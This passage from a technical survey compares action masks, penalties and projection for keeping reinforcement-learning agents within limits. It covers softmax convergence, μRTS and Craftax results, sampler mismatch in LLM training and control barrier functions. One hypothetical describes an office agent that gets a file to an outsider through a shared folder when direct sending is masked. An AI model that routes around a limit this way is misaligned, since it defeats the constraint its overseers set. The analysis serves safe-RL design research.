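Ding and Toh (2025) prove somewhat more hopeful results for the continuous version in *On exploration of an interior mirror descent flow*. They show that these false solutions repel the flow in at least one direction, and that if the flow converges, it converges to a genuine stationary point. When other conditions fail, they suggest adding a random perturbation to the problem.

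Most neural networks aren't trained with plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common optimizer, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so a weak signal can still cause a sizable step. In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) study an idealized relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Applied to the exponential map, it would raise $u$ at a constant rate, and the slack would shrink exponentially instead of as $1/t$. They prove that sign-based training escapes near-stationary regions faster than gradient flow in some simple networks. In their fine-tuning experiments, Adam escaped such regions at small learning rates, while plain stochastic gradient descent did not. The times in the table above are therefore probably too long for many real agents. Rescaling also amplifies noise, but noise still cannot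 push the speed above 1.

### A penalized softmax never reaches zero

Softmax never produces a probability of zero, so penalizing an action can only push its probability toward zero, and the approach is slow here too.

Suppose an agent has two actions, one allowed and one forbidden, and the forbidden one costs $D$ points. The policy has a single parameter $z$, the logit of the forbidden action minus the logit of the allowed one. The forbidden action's probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the expected score is $-Dp$. Gradient flow gives

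$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -D\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Once $p$ is small, this is nearly $dp/dt = -Dp^2$, which is the exponential map's equation run $D$ times as fast, so the probability falls roughly like $1/(Dt)$. With $D = 1$ and a starting probability of 50%, it reaches 1% at about time 108 and one in a million at about time 1,000,000. Raising $D$ to 100 cuts the time to reach one in a million to about 10,000. An action mask sets the probability to zero before training starts.

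Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the gradient on an action's logit is proportional to the action's current probability, so a penalty has less effect as the forbidden action becomes less likely. They prove that the shortfall in expected reward after $t$ updates shrinks like $1/t$ and no faster, assuming exact gradients and a separate logit for every action in every situation. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends the lower bound on the shortfall to every constant step size.

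Large steps can still move the agent far along this curve quickly. With $D = 100$ and a step size of 1, the first update takes $p$ from 50% to about one in 70 billion, and then $p$ barely changes for hundreds of millions of updates. But one bad estimate could make an allowed action just as unlikely, and the agent would have great difficulty recovering. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) notes that softmax training can take exponentially long when the best action has a probability near zero.

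The slow tail comes from softmax, not from penalties in general. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that convergence becomes exponential if the step size grows as the gradient shrinks. It also describes a method that stores the probabilities directly and projects them back onto the set of valid probabilities after each update. This method reaches an optimal policy in a finite number of steps. In the two-action problem with $D = 1$ and a step size of 0.01, it brings $p$ from 50% to exactly zero in 100 updates. The method is harder to use with a neural network, which doesn't store a separate probability for each situation.

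Two common training aids even keep $p$, the probability of the forbidden action, from approaching zero. An entropy bonus rewards the agent for varying its choices. Mei and colleagues prove that it makes convergence exponential, but it also changes the policy that training converges to. With a bonus weight of 0.1 and $D = 1$, $p$ settles at about 45 in a million. A log barrier on the action probabilities is meant to stop good actions from becoming too unlikely early in training. With a weight of 0.01, it would hold $p$ at about 0.5%. A designer who masks the forbidden action first can apply either aid to the allowed actions alone.

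How much a small probability matters depends on how often the agent acts. Suppose training stops when the forbidden action has a probability of one in a million, and customers then make a billion calls to the agent. The expected number of forbidden actions is 1,000, and the chance of at least one in the first million calls is 63%. To keep the chance of any forbidden action below 1% over the full billion calls, $p$ would have to be about one in 100 billion. Even with $D = 100$, training would not reach that value until time 1,000,000,000. Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, since an agent with a one-in-a-million failure rate has a 99% chance of passing all of 10,000 test runs.

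The average can also hide where the risk is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures the probability of a bad output for each query separately and finds many queries where it is small but not zero. Much of the risk in deployment comes from the queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will probably include worse ones. An agent that misbehaves 1% of the time in one situation out of 10,000, and never otherwise, also has an average of one in a million. Somebody who finds that situation can trigger it repeatedly.

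### Four predictions about built-in limits

The small problems above suggest four predictions about agents with built-in limits. These are inferences from the theory that none of the works cited here tests. Policy networks share weights between situations and learn from noisy gradients, so the effects could be weaker or disappear.

1. *The agent learns no aversion to what it could never try.* The office agent's four logits already showed this after a single update, and longer training widens the gap. In the two-action problem, an agent trained under a mask chooses the forbidden action half the time once the designer lifts the mask, whereas an agent trained with a penalty of 1 until time 10,000 chooses it about once in 10,000 times. The robot has the same weakness. If it has a slack of 0.01 and the designer changes the map to $a = 2 - e^{-u}$, it immediately drives at 1.99. This prediction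 would be wrong if agents trained under a mask went on avoiding the action after its removal as reliably as penalized agents do.

2. *The learning signal fades where the limit binds.* At a slack of 0.01, the exponential map passes on 1% of the slope for speed and the squared map passes on 20%. An agent pressed against its limit should therefore be slow to notice that it would now do better elsewhere. Projection should cause a related problem, action aliasing, because many different proposals lead to the same executed action. Masks on a list of actions should suffer less, since the agent can still compare the actions that remain. If only one remains, its probability is 1 and there is nothing to learn.

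3. *The reward for the forbidden outcome remains, so effort shifts to allowed actions that serve it.* Consider again the office agent with a task worth 150 points that it can close only by getting a file to an outsider. Masking the send function leaves the 150 points in place. If saving the file to a shared folder also gets it to the outsider, training will favor the folder. The pull should be stronger when the limit has a high shadow price. A penalty on the send function alone would leave the folder just as attractive.

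4. *Caution moves from the objective into the description of the allowed set, which can be too tight or too loose.* Suppose the robot is really safe only up to a speed of 0.98, but the designer believes the limit is 1. A barrier with a weight of 0.03 would happen to keep the robot at 0.97. With the limit built in and no barrier, the robot ends up at almost exactly 1, so it is too fast on every trip. A designer who knows about the uncertainty could set the limit at 0.95 instead, and the robot would then give up 0.03 units of reward on every trip, however much it trained. A mistake in the description is likely to be repeated in this way, because the agent has no reason to stay back from the line and no means of crossing it.

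## With a fixed list of actions, does masking beat penalties?

Games are convenient for comparing masks with penalties because the rules define which actions are allowed. In most of these comparisons the masked agent learns faster, and in some the penalized agent never learns the task. However, most of the forbidden actions are useless to the agent, so the results are weak evidence about how the two methods compare when a forbidden action would benefit it.

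### Why the masked gradient is correct

With "send outside" masked, the office agent's three allowed actions each had a probability of 0.33, and a reward of 1 for replying gave the gradient (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). Each entry is the reward times the slope of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to one action's logit. With softmax, that slope is 1 minus the probability for the chosen action, and the negative of that action's probability for every other action. The masked action has zero probability, so its entry is also zero.

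Masking is compatible with the policy gradient theorem, which assumes that the action probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's parameters. Huang and Ontañón argue that, in any given situation, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, with slopes of 1 and 0 respectively. The network and the mask therefore form a differentiable policy together, and the gradient above is the gradient of that policy. The mask can change from one situation to the next because training differentiates with respect to the parameters, not the situation.

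### The resource-gathering experiment

Huang and Ontañón tested masks and penalties in μRTS, a minimal real-time strategy game. A worker earns 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. They trained the agents for 500,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in one update. They ran each setup with four random seeds.

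To give an order, the agent first selects a map cell containing the unit it wants to command. Usually only two cells contain a unit it can command, so a random choice finds one 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% on a 24×24 map. The mask let the agent select only valid units to command or attack. The penalized agents could select any cell and received a fixed penalty for each invalid action.

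| Map | Return with mask | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The masked agents needed 9% of the training period to reach a return of 40 on the smallest map and 18% on the largest. The only penalized setup that matched them needed 14% on the smallest map.

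Huang and Ontañón attribute the failure to exploration, writing that penalized agents sometimes struggled to find even the first reward. Penalized agents took up to 3.4% of training to find it, compared with less than 0.1% for masked agents. That still left the penalized agents almost all of the training period, yet on the larger maps they never learned to earn the reward reliably.

A rough calculation suggests why. On the 24×24 map, an agent choosing cells at random makes about 287 invalid selections for each valid one. With a penalty of 1, it loses 287 points on the way to a reward of 1. Even with a penalty of 0.01 it loses almost 3 points. On the 4×4 map it makes only 7 invalid selections, which cost 0.07 points at the lowest penalty. (This ignores the other parts of the order, which the agent also has to get right.)

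On large maps, agents trained with a penalty mainly learn to avoid it. In nearly every setup with a penalty above zero, both invalid selections and the return fell almost to zero. Removing the penalty didn't help either, as agents on the three larger maps then made between 187 and 199 invalid selections per episode.

### How a penalty spreads to allowed actions

Shared weights add to the problem. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses Craftax as its main test, a survival game with 43 actions, of which only five to eight are usually valid. To descend to the next floor, the player must stand on a ladder and have killed eight monsters on the current floor. Otherwise, descending does nothing, so training lowers its logit. But the network represents ladders and other places in similar ways, so the logit falls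 at ladders too, before the agent has reached one.

For a simplified policy with fixed features, they prove that the action's probability when it first becomes valid is at most

$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ is the total downward push on the logit up to that point. In Craftax, an unmasked agent's probability of descending when it could do so fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million steps. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, the probability was between about 50% and 100%.

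An entropy bonus gives this probability a lower bound, but the bound can be too small to be useful. It equals $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a largest reward of 1, a weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is $e^{-10{,}000}$.

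The unmasked agents eventually recovered. After a billion steps in the full version of Craftax, masked agents scored 4% to 13% higher than unmasked ones, depending on the type of network. In two simpler environments, the results were about equal. Invalid actions in Craftax carry no penalty beyond the wasted turn, so this isn't quite a comparison of masks with penalties. Still, the results suggest that the complete failures in μRTS were partly due to harsh penalties and short training.

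In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) object to penalties for a different reason. A single attempt can settle whether an action is allowed, because the answer is fixed, but a penalty mixes that answer with noisy rewards. They study cases where nobody can compute the mask in advance, such as building design, where checking each change may take a long simulation. In their model, every attempt reveals an exact score that depends linearly on $d$ known features of the situation and action. If an agent avoids every action that earlier scores show to be forbidden, it makes at most $d$ forbidden attempts, however many situations there are. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. This is a large improvement on hundreds of penalized attempts, but it doesn't help when even one forbidden attempt is unacceptable.

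### What happens when the mask comes off

The previous section's first prediction was that an agent learns no aversion to an action it could never try. Huang and Ontañón tested something close to this by training agents with the mask and then evaluating them without it.

| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Invalid selections per episode without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
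| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

(The last column counts selections of cells with no valid unit. The agents also made up to 18 selections per episode of units that weren't theirs.)

This supports the prediction. Most penalized agents made almost no invalid selections. The formerly masked agents made them constantly, but were far more useful on the larger maps, where no penalized agent scored above 1. Masked training had taught them which unit to prefer, but not to avoid everything else. Suppose training leaves the right cell's logit 5 points above all the others. Without the mask, the agent picks that cell 91% of the time on a 4×4 map but only about a fifth of the time on a 24×24 map, because the larger map has 575 other cells instead of 15.

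In this test, an invalid selection gained the agent nothing. The results therefore show that the agents lacked an aversion to invalid selections, but not what an agent would do if a forbidden action brought a large reward. The mask also blocked only some kinds of invalid choices, so the agents could still make others throughout training.

Zabounidis and colleagues report a much larger drop. Their masked agents scored between 30 and 46 in Craftax with the true mask, but −0.9 when the mask was replaced with the output of a predictor that these agents had never trained. That predictor could easily have blocked the useful actions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the mask.

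Their measurements of the "descend" action are better evidence. Early in training, an agent trained with a mask gave descending a probability of 30% to 50% in places where it was impossible, while an untrained agent would give it 2.3%. The agent had learned to descend at ladders, and nothing in its training taught it to tell ladders from other places. This is worse than failing to learn an aversion, because training raised the probability of the forbidden action. Similarly, if an office agent may send files to suppliers but a mask stops it from sending them to other outsiders, it could learn a general habit of sending files out, which would show as soon as someone removed the mask.

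One remedy is to teach the network which actions are allowed, as Zabounidis and colleagues do by training it to predict the mask as a second task. Their best Craftax agent scored 43.2 using its own predicted mask, compared with 48.8 using the true one. The predictions were about 99% accurate. If that figure counts each action separately, a predicted mask covering 43 actions would still contain an error every two or three steps, which is acceptable in a game but not for a rule that an agent must never break.

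In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) also note that an agent trained with a logit mask keeps depending on it. They test an ordinary mask for factory scheduling alongside a method that applies negative gradients to invalid actions inside the policy network. They use the mask for outside events such as machine breakdowns and the gradients to teach the network the scheduling rules. Unlike a penalty on reward, these gradients can lower an action's probability even if the agent never takes it. They would still leave the action with a small probability, as softmax always does.

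### Masks on dangerous or tempting actions

Stepping into lava is closer to a real safety problem than selecting an empty cell. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes small grid worlds in which software estimates the risk of every action in every position, then masks the actions that are too risky. On slippery ground near lava, masked agents earned high rewards early with few violations. An unmasked agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

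*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) comes closer to testing temptation. Its agents manage six machine bearings with one repair crew for 8,000 steps. Servicing a bearing costs 25, while doing nothing is free at first but may lead to a failure. The experiments vary the cost of a failure from 100 to 10,000. One group of agents trains with a failure cost ten times the one used in evaluation. For another group, a mask forbids doing nothing whenever a working bearing has less than 25% of its life left.

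| Cost of a failure | Failures, plain PPO | Failures, tenfold penalty | Failures, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

These figures are averages per episode over three seeds, and a repaired bearing repeats its original life. Some differences are within one standard deviation. With DQN, a method that learns the value of each action, the tenfold penalty changed almost nothing and the mask usually saved only one bearing.

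The mask reduced failures more than the penalty did, but it was expensive. At a failure cost of 100, masked PPO agents had a total cost of 56,810 and still had two bearing failures. A conventional planner with a hard rule against failures had a total cost of 49,176 and no failures. The mask required the agent to service any bearing, not necessarily the one about to fail, so an agent could comply and still let a bearing break.

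A running bearing costs 1 per step and a broken one costs nothing, so letting all six fail costs 7,534 plus the six failure charges. This total is lower than the cost of the planner's schedule until a failure costs about 6,900. Below that level, agents that let bearings fail were often doing what their score rewarded. But the tenfold penalty raised a failure cost of 1,000 to 10,000 during training, and DQN still let all six fail. Lee and colleagues suspect discounting, since a cost 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value at a discount factor of 0.99. Discounting can't fully explain DQN's behavior, because the agent could see how much life each bearing had left and could have waited to service it until just before it failed.

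The mask stayed on during evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have gone back to doing nothing once it was removed.

### Sampling with a mask and updating without it

A designer can also apply the mask when the agent chooses an action but leave it out of the gradient calculation. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. In the office example, the agent picks each of the three allowed actions with probability 0.33, but the update treats all four actions as available. If the agent replies and earns 1 point, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), the same as with no mask.

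Suppose every allowed action earns 1 point, so none is better than another. Correct masked updates then average zero. Naive updates average (0.08, 0.08, −0.25, 0.08), which makes the forbidden action less likely, but only because the reward is positive. If every allowed action scores −1 instead, an average update with a step size of 1 raises the unmasked probability of the forbidden action, sending the file, from 25% to 32%, although the agent has never sent it.

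In μRTS, naive masking did surprisingly well on the smallest map, where the agent learned to cross the map for additional resources and reached a return of 59.6. But it scaled poorly. On the 24×24 map, it took 49% of training to converge, compared with 18% for proper masking, and its final return was 38.5. The policy also changed much more between updates, which Huang and Ontañón warn could hurt performance on harder tasks.

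Language-model training can contain the same mismatch. When a model generates practice answers, the software often keeps only the most probable next tokens, either a fixed number (top-k) or enough to cover a set share of the probability (top-p). This is a mask, though it is based on the model's own probabilities rather than on a rule about what is forbidden. If the update then uses the full list of tokens, the result is naive masking. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a fix called "Keep Sampling Mask", which saves the mask from generation and applies it again during the update. This is the same correction as Huang and Ontañón's proper masking. The paper reports that combining it with top-p sampling preserves language consistency during training, but gives no figures for its effect.

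Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) give such figures in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. They prove that the direction of the drift depends on the sign of the average score, as in the office example. Training often scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question, so the scores sum to zero across answers. But failed answers tend to be longer and so contribute more tokens, which makes the average score per token negative. The updates then shift probability toward the tokens that sampling had cut off.

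Training a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without the mask in the update reduced its accuracy from 46% to zero within 50 steps. With the mask restored in the update, accuracy was 69% after 100 steps. A 9-billion-parameter model started at 78.7% and, after ten steps, scored 75.3% without this correction and 84.2% with it. Some of that gain may be recovery, because the model had already gone through 20 uncorrected steps. Sampling from the full list of tokens gave 84.0%, so the mismatch between sampling and the update caused the damage, not the scoring rule.

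*Importance weighting*, a common remedy for mismatches, barely helps here. It multiplies each update by the token's probability under the model divided by its probability under the sampler. For a truncated list, this ratio is the same for every remaining token and averages about 0.99, so the weighting shrinks the drift slightly without changing its direction. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, 98% of the drift remained. They also surveyed training software and published recipes. Of the 55 that disclosed their sampling method, 7 left the mismatch uncorrected.

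## What goes wrong when unsafe continuous actions are replaced?

When an action is a quantity, such as a speed or a thrust, robot designers often use projection, which executes the allowed action nearest to the policy's proposal. This keeps the robot within its limit as long as the designer has described the allowed set correctly. But many different proposals then have the same result, which can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. The allowed set is also hard to work out for a moving machine, and a cautious estimate reduces reward.

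### Two places for the correction

We can plot the delivery robot's possible actions as points, with speed on the horizontal axis and drift on the vertical axis. If both must lie between −1 and 1, the allowed set is a square. Projection doesn't change proposals inside the square. It moves a proposal directly to the right of the square straight left to the edge, so a speed of 3 and a drift of 0.4 become a speed of 1 and a drift of 0.4. A proposal beyond the top right corner, such as a speed of 3 and a drift of 2, moves to the corner.

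If the designer puts this step in the environment, the learning algorithm records the proposed speed of 3. If the step is part of the policy, the algorithm records the executed speed of 1, and the gradient passes back through the projection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best achievable reward is the same either way, so any difference in reward must come from how well the agent learns.

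Most of these agents have two networks. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates the total future reward an action will lead to. If the policy is *deterministic*, meaning it outputs a single action instead of a distribution, training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate.

### How action aliasing stops learning

Suppose the reward for speed is $a - a^2$, so the best speed is 0.5, and the robot currently proposes 3. The limit is 1, so the executed speed is $\min(a, 1)$ and every proposal above 1 earns a reward of 0. With projection in the environment, a perfect critic therefore learns

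$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} a - a^2 & \text{if } a \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } a > 1 \end{cases}$$

which has a slope of zero at 3. With projection in the policy, the critic only rates executed speeds. Its slope at a speed of 1 is −1, which correctly favors slowing down. But the chain rule multiplies this by the slope of the projection, which is zero for proposals above 1:

$$\frac{dQ}{da} = (-1) \times 0 = 0$$

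Either way, the robot keeps proposing 3 and driving at 1.

This is action aliasing, and Markgraf and colleagues describe it for any *convex* allowed set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let $u^b$ be a point on the edge and $n$ a direction pointing straight out from the set at that point. Then

$$\Phi(u^b + \zeta n) = u^b \quad \text{for every } \zeta > 0$$

where $\Phi$ is the projection. The gradient loses its component in the direction $n$ but keeps the component along the edge, so a robot that proposes a speed of 3 and a drift of 0.4 can still learn to drift less.

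At a corner, both components of the gradient are zero. Under the earlier score of speed minus half the squared drift, a robot that proposes a speed of 3 and a drift of 2 scores 0.5 at the corner. It could score 1 by not drifting, but the zero gradient doesn't move it in that direction. The Jacobian of the projection has rank 1 at an edge and rank 0 at a corner. (The rank is the number of independent directions in which the executed action can still move.) Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, point out that the problem can be especially severe early in training, when the network's proposals are likely to be far outside the allowed set.

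The two placements differ in that projection in the policy always removes the outward component exactly, while projection in the environment does so only if the critic is perfect. A real critic is a smooth approximation that may slope a little where it should be flat, and Markgraf and colleagues suggest that such errors can help the agent escape.

*Stochastic* policies, which draw each action from a distribution, are less vulnerable. If the robot's proposals are normally distributed around 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 34% of them fall below 1, where different speeds earn different rewards. If they center on 3 instead, only about one in 30,000 does. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the placement makes no difference for methods whose critic evaluates situations rather than actions. These methods never differentiate through the projection, so both versions make identical updates.

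### A penalty on the correction

Markgraf and colleagues tested both placements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), steering a simple robot around three obstacles, and running a battery and heat pump in a building. They trained deterministic policies with the TD3 algorithm and stochastic ones with A2C, using seven training runs per setup.

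They also penalized the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With projection in the environment, they subtracted this penalty from the reward. With projection in the policy, they either added the distance directly to the actor's training loss or trained a second critic to predict future penalties. The table gives TD3's average returns, and returns closer to zero are better. Each penalized version uses the best of four weights between 0.1 and 2.

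| Task | In environment | In environment, with penalty | In policy | In policy, with distance loss | In policy, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, projection in the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks because several runs failed to converge. Adding a penalty fixed this. Picking the best of four penalty weights makes the penalized versions look better, but the choice hardly matters because 31 of the 32 combinations of task, weight and penalty type improved the average. On every task, at least one of the two penalized versions was statistically as good as penalized projection in the environment, or better. However, projection in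 the policy took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to train, because training requires differentiating the solution of an optimization problem.

With projection in the environment, the penalty was less reliable. It made TD3 worse on the pendulum and building tasks at every weight. In the building, it cut corrections from 17 per episode to about 3 or fewer, so the agent learned to stay within the limits, but it gave up reward to do so. For the stochastic agents trained with A2C, the penalty's effect ranged from a large gain to a large loss. On the pendulum, a weight of 0.5 improved the return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 improved it only to −156. On the obstacle task, every weight made A2C worse. A weight of 2 lowered the return from −19 to −56 and raised the number of corrections from 57 to 100 per episode.

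In principle, this kind of penalty is easier to set than an ordinary one. Suppose going faster always earns more reward. A quadratic penalty alone would let the robot settle slightly above the speed limit of 1, but with projection its proposals settle at exactly 1. Projection already removes any gain from proposing more than 1, so the penalty can have any positive weight and doesn't have to outweigh the shadow price.

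This argument covers only a single decision. Over a whole episode, subtracting the penalty from the reward also discourages the agent from entering situations where corrections are likely, even when those situations are worth entering. That could explain the lost reward in the building.

Adding the distance to the training loss avoids this side effect, but the slope of the squared distance falls to zero at the limit. The loss can therefore bring a proposal of 3 down to 1 but not to the best speed of 0.5. Markgraf and colleagues report that the penalty critic can bring proposals to the inside of the allowed set as well as to its edge. This difference fits the results, since the distance loss did better only on the obstacle task, where the best allowed action is usually on the edge.

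A larger comparison also supports combining the two methods. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 algorithms on simulated robots, with ten runs each. For TD3 with projection in the environment, penalizing forbidden proposals raised the average return in 10 of 12 constrained settings, though many of the gains were small.

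### Alternatives to projecting and penalizing

Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the projection by training the network to imitate a target action. Their method, based on the *Frank-Wolfe* algorithm, computes the target by starting from the executed action and moving a small fraction of the way toward the best allowed action according to the critic's slope. In the example where 0.5 is the best speed, the robot proposes 3 and executes 1. The critic's slope at 1 is negative (−1), so the best allowed speed according to the slope is the lowest one, which is also −1. Moving 5% of the way from 1 to −1 gives a target of 0.9, and training pulls the network's output from 3 toward 0.9.

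On a simulated running robot with a power limit, this method scored 6,513 points, compared with 1,399 for projection in the policy and 2,747 for a simpler use of projection. The simpler version trained its critic only on executed actions, but its actor followed the critic's slope at the proposed actions, where the critic had no data. Kasaura and colleagues fixed this by training the critic on proposed actions. Plain projection in the environment then scored 8,255 points on the same robot and limit, compared with 6,213 for the Frank-Wolfe method, with TD3 as the base algorithm. The Frank-Wolfe method did better on a robot arm, but it was slow to train with large batches.

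Other methods change how forbidden proposals map to allowed actions. *Alpha-projection* pulls a forbidden proposal toward a central point of the allowed set until it reaches the edge. In the square, a speed of 3 and a drift of 2 become a speed of 1 and a drift of 0.67, so the robot can still learn to drift less. But forbidden proposals on the same line from the center still become the same action. *Radial squashing* avoids this by compressing all distances from the center with an S-shaped function, but only about 1% of the slope gets through when a proposal is three times as far from the center as the edge.

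With TD3 on the running robot, Kasaura and colleagues measured 9,165 points for alpha-projection and 8,736 for radial squashing, both higher than plain projection. The two methods also needed much less computation than projection in the policy. But with SAC, another algorithm, radial squashing scored −2 on one version of the robot-arm task, where plain projection scored 18. Kasaura and colleagues do not explain this failure.

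Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) sample actions only from within the allowed set, which is the continuous counterpart of an action mask. The agent executes every action it samples, so different proposals are never replaced by the same safe action. Markgraf and colleagues note that methods of this kind often need to compute the center or edge of the set quickly, which limits them to sets whose shape allows it.

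When the set of allowed actions has an awkward shape, a designer can use a *normalizing flow*, the invertible mapping network described earlier. *FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) tested one on each of five tasks. Between 86% and 99.98% of the outputs were allowed, and the software projected the rest onto the allowed set. The method trained two to three times faster than the Frank-Wolfe method, with similar or better returns. However, the flow could produce only 78% of the allowed actions for the running robot, and between 82% and 98% in the other tasks. If the flow cannot produce the best action, the agent cannot learn to take it.

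The correction can also be gradual. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, start from a common safety design that hands control to a backup controller whenever the system gets too close to danger. The executed action then doesn't depend on the proposal at all, so aliasing is total. Their alternative blends the two actions:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{proposed}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{backup}}$$

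The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 far from danger to 1 at the boundary, and the agent learns how sharply it rises. If the sharpness is 5, $\lambda$ is 0.08 when half the safety margin remains and 0.6 when a tenth remains. The gradient is multiplied by $1-\lambda$, so the learning signal still fades near the boundary but reaches zero only at the boundary itself.

On a simulated quadrotor, blending earned 741 points with no violations, while switching to the same kind of backup earned 18 points with 50 violations. On a simpler task, controlling blood glucose, switching did slightly better. Cao and colleagues also tested a cart that had to balance a pole 0.1 or 0.2 meters away from where the backup controller was steering it. The agent's reliance on the backup kept falling with blending, but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps with switching.

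### Which actions are safe?

All of these methods need a description of the set of allowed actions. For a moving machine, that set must exclude actions that make later harm unavoidable, as well as those that cause immediate harm. Suppose a robot that can brake at 2 meters per second squared is driving toward a wall at 4 meters per second. It needs 4 meters to stop, so at 3 meters from the wall it can no longer avoid a crash.

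The robot therefore has to stay in a *control-invariant set*, a set of states from which some available action always keeps it in the set. For a robot at distance $d$ from the wall with speed $v$, these are the states where $d \ge v^2/4$. A *control barrier function* $h$ is zero at the edge of such a set and positive inside. In this example, $h = d - v^2/4$. The rule is that $h$ may fall only at a limited rate, which shrinks to zero at the edge:

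$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

With acceleration $u$, the rate of change of $h$ is $-v - uv/2$, so the rule becomes

$$u \le -2 + \frac{2\alpha h}{v}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and a speed of 4, the robot may accelerate at up to 2 when it is 12 meters from the wall. At 6 meters it must brake at 1 or more, and at 4 meters it must brake at 2, its maximum. A filter projects each proposed acceleration onto the allowed range, but it can be overcautious. At 6 meters the robot could safely travel another 2 meters before braking, and a larger $\alpha$ would let it brake later.

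A mistake in the set matters more. If the designer assumes the brakes are half as strong as they really are, a robot moving at 4 meters per second must stay 8 meters from the wall instead of 4. If the designer assumes they are twice as strong, the robot may come within 2 meters before braking fully, and it hits the wall at about 2.8 meters per second.

### The cost of a cautious safe set

The fourth prediction was that building in a limit moves caution from the score into the description of the allowed set. Computing the largest invariant set on a grid quickly becomes impractical for complex machines, which gives their designers good reason to be cautious. With 100 values for each of 10 variables, the grid has $10^{20}$ points. The set of allowed actions also needs to be convex to guarantee that the nearest allowed action is unique. If a robot can safely pass an obstacle on the left or right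 but not go straight, a convex set must leave out one side.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* measures the drawbacks of this caution. Its method starts with a small set of provably safe states and adds every state from which a backup policy can reach that set in time without breaking the limit. The software checks this by simulating the backup policy, so the policy itself needs no proof. A poor backup policy only makes the expanded set smaller. The experiments compare a hand-designed backup policy with one trained by reinforcement learning to reach the small set quickly.

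In one task, a vehicle follows a winding path that swings 2.5 meters to each side, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 meters of the center. In the other, a quadrotor flies a vertical loop that goes above a 3-meter ceiling. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
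|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Conventional barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

Some error is unavoidable because the paths go outside the limits; even a vehicle that followed its path perfectly up to the limit would have a sideways error of about 0.35 meters. Most of the remaining error with the hand-designed backup came from caution. The learned backup increased the measured size of the vehicle's safe set from 0.23 to 0.33 and cut the error almost in half, with no loss of safety. With the learned backup, the quadrotor could recover from 84% of relevant states, up from 60%. Near the ceiling, that share rose from 36% to 69%.

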